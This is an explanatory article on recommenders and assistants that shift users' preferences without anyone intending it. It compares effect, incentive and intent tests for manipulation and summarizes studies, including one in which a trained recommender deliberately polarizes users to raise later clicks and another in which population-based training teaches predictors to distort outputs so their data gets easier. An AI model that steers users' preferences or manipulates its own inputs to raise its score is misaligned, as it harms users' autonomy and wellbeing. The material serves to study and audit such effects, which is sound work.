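# Engagement-optimized recommenders and assistants that change what users want without aiming to

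## Three tests for manipulation and why they disagree

Recommenders and assistants are AI systems that many companies train on how people respond to them. A recommender chooses which items to show each user, such as the next video, post or product. An assistant is a chatbot built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Assistants include companion apps, which companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. Users change over time, partly because of what these systems show and tell them, and some of those changes raise the score that the system learns from. Researchers disagree about whether such changes can be manipulation when nobody intended them, largely because they apply different tests for manipulation.

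A hypothetical video service trains its recommender to increase watch time. Its library has many short prank clips but few good documentaries. One user starts out liking both. People who have watched a few pranks tend to come back for more, so the recommender shows this user more of them. Six months later, the user opens the app hoping for a prank and would choose one over a documentary. Watch time has gone up. Nobody at the company planned the change, and no design document mentions it. In this example, the recommender also has no learned representation of a goal to make anyone like pranks.

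Real services judge their recommenders this way. *UniFormer* (2026) describes a seven-day live test of a new recommender on 5% of traffic at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. Watch time rose by 0.73% on the main app and 1.11% on a lighter version of it. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that retention rose by about 0.16%, or roughly a million extra users a day, in month-long tests with tens of millions of daily users in each group. Tests this short can detect gains of that size, but they are poorly suited to showing whether anyone's tastes changed over half a year.

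### How a system learns from a score

An ordinary recommender predicts how long a user would watch each video it could show, and the service shows the videos with the highest predicted watch times. The service then logs what the user did, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions, that determine its output) so that its next predictions are closer to the logged behavior.

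Developers first train an assistant's language model to predict the next piece of text in books, websites and conversations. Then people rate or compare its answers, developers fit a second model to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model rates highly. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its score measures approval, which can differ from quality. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which maps possible definitions of manipulation, mentions one possible explanation for why chatbots sound authoritative when they are wrong, which is that the tone may have fooled the raters.

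Reinforcement learning in general is training by reward. The system acts, receives a reward, and learns to act in ways that bring in more. What it adds to plain prediction is credit for later steps. In the usual form the system learns to maximise a discounted sum,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a documentary would hold our user for 30 minutes tonight and a prank session for 20. A myopic system, one that learns to score well on the current step only, has $\gamma = 0$ and shows the documentary. Now suppose that the pranks also strengthen the user's taste for pranks, and that this adds 3 minutes to each of the next ten evenings. With $\gamma = 0.9$ those extra minutes are worth about 17.6, the pranks come to 37.6 in all, and the documentary loses. Taste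 appears nowhere in the sum. It is only the reason why the later terms are larger.

Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has put a version of this into production. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that credits a recommended image with the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the same session, giving less weight to later ones. The reward works with ordinary predictive rankers as well as with reinforcement learning, so a recommender can get credit for later steps even if nobody calls it a reinforcement learner. The company wanted to train on return visits directly, but these are sparse, delayed and hard to trace to any one recommendation, so its engineers looked for early signs of them. They studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous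 two weeks, and looked for behaviours that preceded a jump to three or more active days in each of the next two. About 4% of these users made the jump.

The kinds of influence a recommender learns depend partly on how far ahead its score looks. A sensational headline can get a click in a single step, but addicting a user takes many. Carroll and colleagues find it ironic that platforms took up long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait, since those measures also make room for slower influence that is harder to detect. They add that short-horizon systems carry some of the same risk. Engineers repeatedly retrain and retune these systems, and if they keep the versions that earn the most, they may end up selecting for long-term effects that no single round of training rewarded.

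### What a preference is

An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system they interact with. What users want is harder to observe than what they do, and all the data in the training loop so far (minutes, saves, ratings and active days) measure behaviour. The 4% who took up Pinterest may have come to like it more, or they may have needed it for a project such as redoing a kitchen.

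The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. A belief, by contrast, is about how things are. Learning only that the service's documentaries are badly made would change our user's choices without changing their taste. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a related distinction between two kinds of preference change. When the change comes from learning, we can still say the person has the same underlying desires, now better informed. In what the paper calls genuine value change, for instance through drift, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

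Moods change what people want only temporarily. A tired person may want a prank video tonight and a documentary on Sunday, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that hunger, arousal and scarcity all alter what people find desirable in the moment. Habits are harder to separate from preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines preference broadly enough to include habits, as automatic processes that bring about liking or disliking. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a person can keep opening an app on the bus long after getting any pleasure from it. But a habit can also be how a preference starts. The paper describes a feedback loop in which preference shapes behaviour and behaviour, often coming first, gives rise to new preferences.

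Watch time does not distinguish between any of these. *Recommended Selves* (2026) takes the economist Amartya Sen's argument that we cannot infer a person's preferences from their actions alone and applies it to recommenders, whose behavioural signals correlate poorly with what users want to want. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. Our user may well have changed at only one of these levels, since a person can watch pranks every evening while still wishing to be someone who watches documentaries.

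Another problem is which preferences to judge by. The Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an AI system making a series of decisions, has one fixed reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which scores the move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces it with a family $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the person's current preferences and can change under the AI's influence. The same evening of pranks can then score badly under the person's January preferences and well under their July preferences. The claim that our video service gives people what they want is true by the July preferences, which the service helped to shape.

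### Effect, incentive and intent

Carroll and colleagues sort notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. These yield three tests, because covertness and harm can both describe what happens to the person and so form a single test.

Under the effect criterion, an influence is manipulative if it has a certain effect on the person, whatever produced it. The person might be unable to tell what was moving them, end up worse off, or both. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. They use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows and assents, and from coercion, where the person knows and does not assent. The word "attempting" implies some intent, so a pure effect test would have to drop it. Harm is a difficult test to apply because some apparent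 manipulation benefits its target, and because judging whether someone is worse off requires a baseline. For a recommender, the baseline might be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or no platform at all, and each can give a different answer.

Under the incentive criterion, an influence is suspect if producing it raises the score the system is trained on. One way to check is to draw a causal diagram with arrows from the system's choice to the things it affects, and from those to the score. If a path from the choice to the score runs through the user's preferences, there is an incentive to change them. In the video case, a path runs from tonight's recommendation to the user's taste, and from there to the minutes watched on later evenings. It reaches the score only if the score counts those evenings.

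Under the intent criterion, an influence is manipulative only if the influencer intends it. Carroll and colleagues propose a deliberately minimal definition for AI systems, in which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about minds or moral status, and they insist that designers remain responsible whether or not the system has intent. More exact definitions exist, some modelled on criminal law, and philosophers disagree about how much intention even human manipulation requires.

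The three tests lead to different conclusions about the video service. Under the effect criterion, whether it manipulates depends on facts about the user, though its influence looks likely to be covert, since few people could say how their feed came to look as it does. Under the incentive criterion, the service is suspect once its objective includes viewing on later evenings. Under the intent criterion, it is not manipulative, because the recommender is stipulated to have no intent and the company did not plan to change what users want.

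Even careful writers switch between these tests. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), first gives a common expert definition of manipulation as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness, which is an intent test with covertness added. It then describes the "unintended manipulative effects" of products that developers have optimised for engagement (measured use such as clicks, messages or return visits). Both usages are reasonable, but a product can have such effects without meeting the report's definition of manipulation.

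### Cases that pull the tests apart

Two cases show that the three tests are logically independent, though they may still agree nearly always in practice, in which case any one of them could stand in for the others.

The first example is an untrained system. Before training starts, developers fill a model's parameters with random numbers. Carroll and colleagues point out that such a system could, with extremely low probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way. An untrained chatbot almost always produces gibberish, but there is a minute chance that it prints a perfectly judged guilt trip and the reader gives in, even though no score rewarded the message and nothing aimed at it. The practical danger is negligible, but the example shows that a system can have a manipulative effect without an incentive to manipulate.

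A much more likely related case is a language model that has only been pretrained. Novels and websites contain plenty of manipulative talk, and a model that learned to predict them can reproduce it, even though its training rewarded only matching the text and took no account of readers' reactions. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn against looking only at a system's objective, since the manipulative behavior here comes from the data.

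In the second case, by contrast, a system has an incentive to change people but never does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the trained system shows it. The paper's example is a content recommender that predicts some types of user better than others. Driving away the hard-to-predict users would improve its accuracy, so the incentive is present, but a myopic training method may keep it from being revealed. Even a revealed incentive can go unpursued because there is too little data, the training is too short, the model is too small, or training has settled on a local optimum. Our video recommender might have a score that counts six months of watching, yet never see enough six-month histories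 to learn that recommending pranks raises the score. The incentive criterion would still flag it, even though its users' tastes had not changed.

A system can also meet the incentive and effect tests without apparent intent. Many learning systems occasionally try a random action to find out how it scores. If one of these actions happens to be covert and harmful, and the score would reward it, the incentive and the effect are both present, yet the system seems to have acted by accident. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a definition that leaves out intent too broad. Including intent is difficult too, because there is no agreement on how to measure it or how much of it should be enough.

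### What depends on the choice of test

The incentive criterion covers the most systems. Almost any system that learns from human reactions can score better by changing the humans, and sometimes everybody wants it to. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement learning system that decides the order of maths exercises. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without one. So an incentive is a better reason to examine a system than to conclude that it is manipulative. The intent criterion may cover very few systems, at least while nobody can reliably establish what a trained model aims at. The effect criterion falls somewhere in between, depending on how one settles the argument about harm.

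The choice of test also affects who is responsible for the result. If manipulation requires a particular intention, and neither the recommender nor anyone at the company had it, then on a strict reading nobody manipulated the user, however much the user has changed. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes several ways around this. One can impute an intention to the system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or the user's intention, or rely on foreseeable effects, much as negligence law does. This last option replaces the test of intention with a test of what the company should have expected. An incentive test ties responsibility to the company more directly, because its staff chose the score the system optimizes.

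Each test calls for different measurements. To check for incentives, an auditor needs to know what the training score measures, over what period, and what data the system was trained on. The auditor can do this before anyone uses the product. Developers can also address the incentive in training, by penalising influence in the score or by training the system as though its outputs had no effect on users' tastes. To check for intent, an auditor has to look inside the model, or vary its circumstances and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.

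Measuring effects requires human participants and usually a comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments separately measured how often the model used manipulative cues and how far participants' beliefs or behaviour moved compared with a control condition. A safeguard that counts only the cues could approve our video service, because a prank clip contains none. The selection of clips changed the user over months, and detecting that change requires following users for months and comparing them with people who had a different feed or none.

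Asking users what they want would also help. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask its users "how much time would you want to spend next month on Facebook?" and have the recommender take the answer into account. They also note that the platform has a financial reason to ignore some of the answers.

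## A predictor that makes its users easier to predict

A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users, but also if they change in ways that make them easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied which training methods lead a system to exploit this effect when nobody intended it to. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had presented an early version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop the year before, in 2019.

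*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea that predictions can change what they predict to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy. A prediction about people can make itself true, as when a service predicts that a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently and so gets the click. It can also make itself false, as when a forecast of light traffic sends drivers onto the road. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike added the question of whether training will teach a system to change its own data because the change improves its score.

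*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A crash-prediction system trained on summer data will encounter snowy roads in winter, but that shift is not auto-induced because the system did not cause the snow. A working collision alarm does change its own data, because drivers brake and have fewer crashes, and that shift is desirable. A news recommender that narrows its readers' interests also changes its own data, but its designers wanted it to better predict the interests readers already had.

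### Changing the audience and changing the person

Suppose a news service has 100 readers. It predicts clicks correctly 90% of the time for 50 readers and 50% of the time for the other 50, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If 40 of the hard-to-predict readers leave, accuracy rises to 83%, although nobody's tastes have changed. Accuracy would also reach 83% if all 100 stayed and the hard-to-predict readers' interests narrowed until the service predicted their clicks correctly 77% of the time.

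Covariate shift is a change in the mix of users, or in $P(x)$, where $x$ is the user. Concept shift is a change in what a given user clicks, or in $P(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike connect covariate shift with self-selection, as when an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts people with extreme views and puts off moderates. They connect concept shift with the illusory truth effect, in which seeing a false story can make it seem more accurate. This presumably makes the reader more interested in similar stories.

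Only concept shift can be an induced preference shift. The distinction also matters for what a service may fairly do. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) think it is fine for a recommender to build loyalty by serving people well, but not to try to influence their preferences. Accuracy and watch-time figures don't show which of the two has happened.

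### How an incentive stays hidden

The recommender has an incentive to drive away hard-to-predict readers, but whether training reveals that incentive depends on what training measures. A myopic recommender adjusts itself after each recommendation using only the click that followed, so it gets no signal when a reader leaves and cannot learn that departures help. If the company adds another layer of training that compares whole recommenders after some weeks, the comparison includes the benefit of those departures. This reveals the incentive, even though the definition of accuracy is the same. The recommender still may not pursue it, for instance because changing readers' interests improves accuracy more.

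Machine learning already relies on hiding incentives from models. A model would score better on a test if it had memorised the answers, and developers prevent this by keeping the test data out of training rather than by changing how they score the test.

Hiding an incentive to change people's preferences also differs from rewarding a system for keeping those preferences fixed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike often prefer hiding the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds, for instance when they hear a good argument.

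It is hard to tell from a learner's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden from it or just too difficult to pursue. The paper therefore uses two "unit tests", a programming term for small checks of one thing at a time. Both are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive that training reveals to it.

### Two targets and a threshold

In the supervised learning test, the learner predicts two numbers at every step, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with no other information to go on. Both come from bell curves centred on zero. A hidden state $s$, either 0 or 1, controls the spread of $y_1$:

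$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1), \qquad s_{t+1} = 0 \text{ if and only if } \hat{y}_2 > 0.5$$

The learner's loss is its squared error. Zero is the most accurate prediction for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, but a prediction above 0.5 for $y_2$ removes all the randomness from $y_1$ on the next step.

The paper does not quantify this trade-off, but it is easy to calculate when $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the two squared errors are summed. Predicting $c$ for a target with mean zero and variance $v$ has an average squared error of $v + c^2$.

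| Prediction for $y_2$ | Cost from $y_1$ | Cost from $y_2$ | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at every step | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5, first step | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Just above 0.5, every later step | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The distorted prediction increases the loss by 0.25 now and reduces it by 1 on the next step. A learner that weighted the next step more than a quarter as much as the present one would do better by distorting.

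A predictor does not learn this through ordinary training. Gradient descent, the standard method, moves each prediction slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. On average this pulls $\hat{y}_2$ back towards zero, and the adjustment does not account for $y_1$ being easier to predict on the following step.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of models that change the data they predict, and gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a performatively stable model. A model is performatively stable if, on the data its use produces, no other model has lower loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, since that data never contradicts it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when every model is measured on the data its own use produces. Predicting zero for both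 targets is stable, but its loss of 2 is far from optimal.

They also split a new model's loss into two parts. Let $D(\phi)$ be the data produced by the current model $\phi$, and $D(\theta)$ the data that a new model $\theta$ would produce:

$$\text{loss of } \theta = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

The first part measures learning, or how well $\theta$ fits the world as it is, and the bracket measures steering, or how much $\theta$ gains by changing the world. If $\phi$ is the honest predictor and $\theta$ the distorted one, learning contributes 2.25 and steering contributes $-1$. The distorted predictor is worse at prediction as most people understand it, but it has the lower loss.

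### A game against one's past self

In the reinforcement learning test, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the reward on the next step. An agent that keeps defecting averages −1/2 per step, compared with 0 for one that keeps cooperating.

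The agent is supposed to be myopic, so it should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it stands for any sacrifice of present reward that makes later inputs more favourable, such as showing someone a slightly worse recommendation tonight to make them easier to please tomorrow.

The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. The baseline training method, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it. Here it excludes every reward after the current step.

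### Adding population-based training

The baseline learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, a method that developers use to find good settings automatically. It works as follows:

1. Several learners train side by side for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The method ranks them by performance, which in these tests means the loss or reward on the interval's last step.
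3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned.
4. It randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the learner, and starts another interval.

This puts an outer loop of selection around the inner loop of ordinary training. Both use the same loss or reward as before.

Suppose ten learners are run on the supervised test. Nine predict roughly zero for $y_2$, and noise in the data has pushed the tenth above 0.5. When the method ranks them, the tenth has an expected loss of about 1.25 and the others about 2. Any single measurement is noisy, but the tenth is the most likely to rank first and have its parameters copied into a weaker learner. No step identifies why the tenth did well.

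With large populations, learners often failed both tests. Shorter intervals made failure more common because they allow more rounds of selection, and larger populations did too because they are more likely to contain an outlier worth copying.

Learners failed even when the interval was a single step, so the outer loop's longer horizon doesn't fully explain the failures. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike think selection also exploits a correlation, because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step and is getting the benefit. In their example, five cooperators each earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 1/2, and is copied over a second agent. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector gets −1/2 and is the next to be overwritten. One step later both defectors earn −1/2, and the cooperators are ahead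 again.

The researchers tested the two explanations separately. When an outer loop added up rewards over the whole interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as expected if looking ahead causes cooperation. To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. They set it to ignore future rewards. If both states were equally common, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2. But an agent that tends to repeat its last action mostly gets 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects, so its estimate for cooperation can be as high or higher. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time.

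This last result depended on the agents' starting conditions. The researchers gave each agent one artificial memory of a badly rewarded defection and started it as though it had just cooperated. Without that start, the agents always learned to defect. So Q-learning can produce non-myopic behavior, but these runs do not show that it often would.

Carlsmith (2023) draws a general lesson from these experiments in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of a longer report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. Developers often pick a natural unit, such as a day or a conversation, and assume that training only rewards good results within it. Carlsmith calls this unit the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actually pushes the system to do well, and it can differ from the intuitive episode without anyone noticing. Even a language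 model learning to predict the next fragment of text gets some training pressure to prepare for later fragments.

### A simulated news service

The researchers also built a crude model of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Two updates follow. For a reader of type $x$ who has seen top article $\hat{y}$,

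$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\, W_{x,\hat{y}}, \qquad W_{x,\hat{y}} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat{y}} + 0.003$$

where $g_x$ is that type's loyalty to the site and $W_{x,\hat{y}}$ is its interest in the article. The simulation then rescales the reader type's interests, so that a gain in one topic comes at the expense of the others. Readers therefore always grow more interested in whatever they see. The simulation assumes that influence exists and cannot be evidence that real readers respond this way. It can show whether the choice of training method makes the influence larger.

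The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, with matched random starting points. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster and further. Readers' interests also drifted sooner and ended up further from where they began, and the mix of readers changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader.

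Higher accuracy might itself cause more drift, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with less drift below 60% accuracy and more drift above it. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison is not conclusive, because drift builds up over time and learners with the outer loop spend more of the run at high accuracy, having reached it sooner.

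Farquhar and colleagues later reran a version of this simulation 100 times and added a recommender that chose articles at random. That recommender also caused some drift, as the simulation's rules guaranteed. They also tried a training method that gives no credit for rewards gained through changes in readers' tastes, which slowed the drift but didn't stop it. In a simulation like this one, removing the incentive to change readers' tastes does not protect them from drift, because any recommender that repeatedly shows readers what they like will make them like it more.

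### Moving the learners around

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every step they all move to the next copy. If a learner sacrifices reward now to improve its surroundings, a competitor gets the later benefit. Population-based training ranks learners against one another, so the sacrifice lowers the learner's chance of being copied.

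In the unit tests this reduced bad behaviour almost to the baseline. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in the news simulation. It had no significant effect on the drift caused by population-based training, and without population-based training it mostly slowed learning. The researchers think the technique does not suit an environment whose copies diverge. In the prisoner's dilemma, copies differ only in whether the last move was to cooperate or defect. In the news simulation, each copy has its own readers, and after a few hundred steps one copy's audience may want quite different articles from another's, so a learner that keeps moving between copies has to serve every audience.

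Farquhar and colleagues got a worse result in their rerun. Swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it increased drift, because training on varied audiences made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders showed each type of reader the same topic more often. The researchers also point out that a learner returns to each copy after a full rotation and can still benefit from what it did there, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

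### What the objective leaves out

A causal diagram of the supervised test has a path from the prediction of $y_2$ to the next state, and from there to the next step's loss. If an auditor applying the incentive criterion counts that later loss, every learner is suspect, including those trained by gradient descent alone, which behaved as intended. If the auditor leaves it out, every learner is cleared, including those that population-based training had taught to distort their predictions. Both kinds of learner have the same objective, so the auditor also has to know how the system was trained, including any selection between versions.

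The intent criterion would clear the distorting learner too. It consists of two numbers, the predictions themselves, and has nowhere to represent an aim.

Running the unit tests on a finished assistant is harder. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a forum post by one of the researchers behind the tests, proposes trying the prisoner's dilemma on language models but reports no results. The tests were meant for training methods, so a finished model must first be given the goal. Putting the goal in the prompt would make a failure hard to interpret. Further myopic training inside the game would be more informative, but a model that cooperated might only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. That text probably also includes the paper describing the test.

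Large recommenders already have outer loops. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes AI agents that propose changes to the reinforcement learning model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. A fast loop screens the proposals offline, and a slow loop tests those that pass on live users and judges them by the company's main business metrics. On the YouTube-wide metric, the average gain was larger than the gains from 64% of the changes launched through the usual manual process in the previous six months. Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent in some cases, and selecting between designs is less precise than copying learned parameters. An auditor would still want to know how long the live tests last and whether each user stays with one version throughout, because the longer a version keeps the same users, the more its score reflects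 its effects on them.

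## Simulated recommenders that change what their users like

In the news simulation, readers came to like whatever they saw. Two other simulations modeled more complicated user responses and trained recommenders by reinforcement learning. In the first of these, the recommender learned to show people articles they would probably not click. The second included a myopic recommender, which changed its users even though its training did not reward it for doing so.

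### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph that connects a system's decisions to its rewards through the things they affect. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used these graphs to work out which variables a system might have an incentive to observe and which to control. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable affects another, and a dashed arrow into a decision means the system knows the variable when it decides.

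*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) includes such a diagram for a media feed. At step 1, the state $S_1$ is the service's record of the user's recent clicks, and the service makes a recommendation $A_1$. The user's response produces a new record $S_2$, and the reward $R_1$ depends on what changed between $S_1$ and $S_2$. At step 2, the service recommends $A_2$, the record becomes $S_3$, and the reward is $R_2$.

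This version leaves out the user. Suppose Alice and Bob are students who both clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable, $\theta$, for the interests that clicks do not reveal. $\theta$ affects the next record, and the previous recommendation affects $\theta$ because what people read can change their interests.

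Two kinds of path now lead from the first recommendation to a reward:

$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_1 \qquad\qquad A_1 \rightarrow \theta_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_2$$

The designers want the recommender to use the first path, on which a good recommendation gets a click. On the second path, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which change how the user responds to the next recommendation, and that response earns the later reward. If the score counts rewards only up to $R_1$, the second path doesn't affect it, so myopic systems tend to pass the incentive criterion.

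A path through $\theta$ means that the recommender can affect its reward by changing the user. If some such change would also raise the expected reward, the recommender has an incentive to make it, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable". A trained recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect interests. The difference between learnable and exploited tampering resembles the earlier distinction between incentives that are present and incentives that a system pursues.

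### Polarising first, satisfying later

To see whether a recommender would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 articles to each user. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. The simulation has five types of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources.

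Users change only when a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side. Their chance of clicking on their own side's articles is then multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Centrists have no opposing side, so they never change. The rule deliberately simplifies a finding from social media research that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

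This rewards polarisation. Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the strong left user were shown 30 left-wing articles, they would click on 12 on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would get only 0.7 clicks, but it would raise the chance of a click on a left-wing article to its maximum of 75%. The remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

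The recommender had to discover such a strategy without knowing the rule or the user's type. After training by Q-learning, it treated left-wing users in three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although few of them got clicks.
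3. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, it recommended what they already liked. It also used the strategy on four types of user absent from training, and the recommender learned it again in repeated training runs. The middle phase is hard to explain except as tampering, because articles the user is unlikely to click are of little use to the recommender unless they can change the user.

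Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It got a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying, since training produced a recommender that tampers even though one without a strategy of tampering did about as well. But some of the crude recommender's success probably came from accidental polarisation. About three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.1 those three would raise the strong left user's chance of clicking from 40% to 53%.

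The learning method also limits how far the results apply to real services. The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because they wanted to know whether the best policy tampers with users. Industrial systems combine Q-learning with large neural networks, so they have no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless policy.

### Forecasting where a feed leads

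A company would ideally find out how a recommender changes people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to forecast this from old logs. (Micah Carroll, the lead author, also led the later paper on definitions of manipulation.)

The logs contain what each user saw and what they chose, but not what they wanted. To get from choices to preferences, the method assumes a rule for how people choose. If $u$ is a list of numbers describing the user's preferences and $x$ describes an item in the same terms, then

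$$P(\text{choose } x) \propto P(x \text{ in feed}) \cdot e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

where $x \cdot u$ measures how well the item matches the preferences. A large $\beta$ means that the user nearly always picks the best match, and a small one means that they choose almost at random. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their next preferences, and the rule turns the estimate into a predicted choice. Training then adjusts the network whenever the prediction differs from the real choice. Nobody has to specify how preferences change, because the network learns this from the sequence of choices.

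To forecast a new recommender's effects, the researchers let it produce a feed and have the network simulate the user's choice. They add both to the history and repeat. A related network works backwards to estimate what users liked at the start, which lets the researchers estimate what those users would have come to like under a different recommender.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Users start out with preferences near 130°. At each step they tend to adopt "convenient" preferences, which are those they expect their feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to look like the present one. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their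 preferences are near 80°, and gave this effect more strength near 270°. Predictable users generate more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those angles.

After training on 7,500 ten-step histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the exact model of the simulated users. It tolerated moderate errors in the choice rule, but larger ones made its estimates worse.

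### Safe shifts

A forecast of how preferences will change is not enough to judge whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts", changes that they are willing to trust, rather than defining bad ones. They flag a recommender for closer examination if its users' preferences change in ways that are far from every safe shift.

In their first safe shift, users keep their initial preferences. This is crude, since people's tastes change anyway. The second, which they call a natural preference shift, is the change that would occur under a recommender that chose at random. Ideally they would know how a person's tastes would develop if that person could see everything available and choose freely, and a random feed is a rough substitute. It doesn't steer users toward anything in particular, though most people wouldn't choose to use anything like it.

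The distance between the actual preferences $u_t$ and the safe ones is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chose. In other words, it compares how much the user likes their choices with how much they would have liked the same items under the safe preferences.

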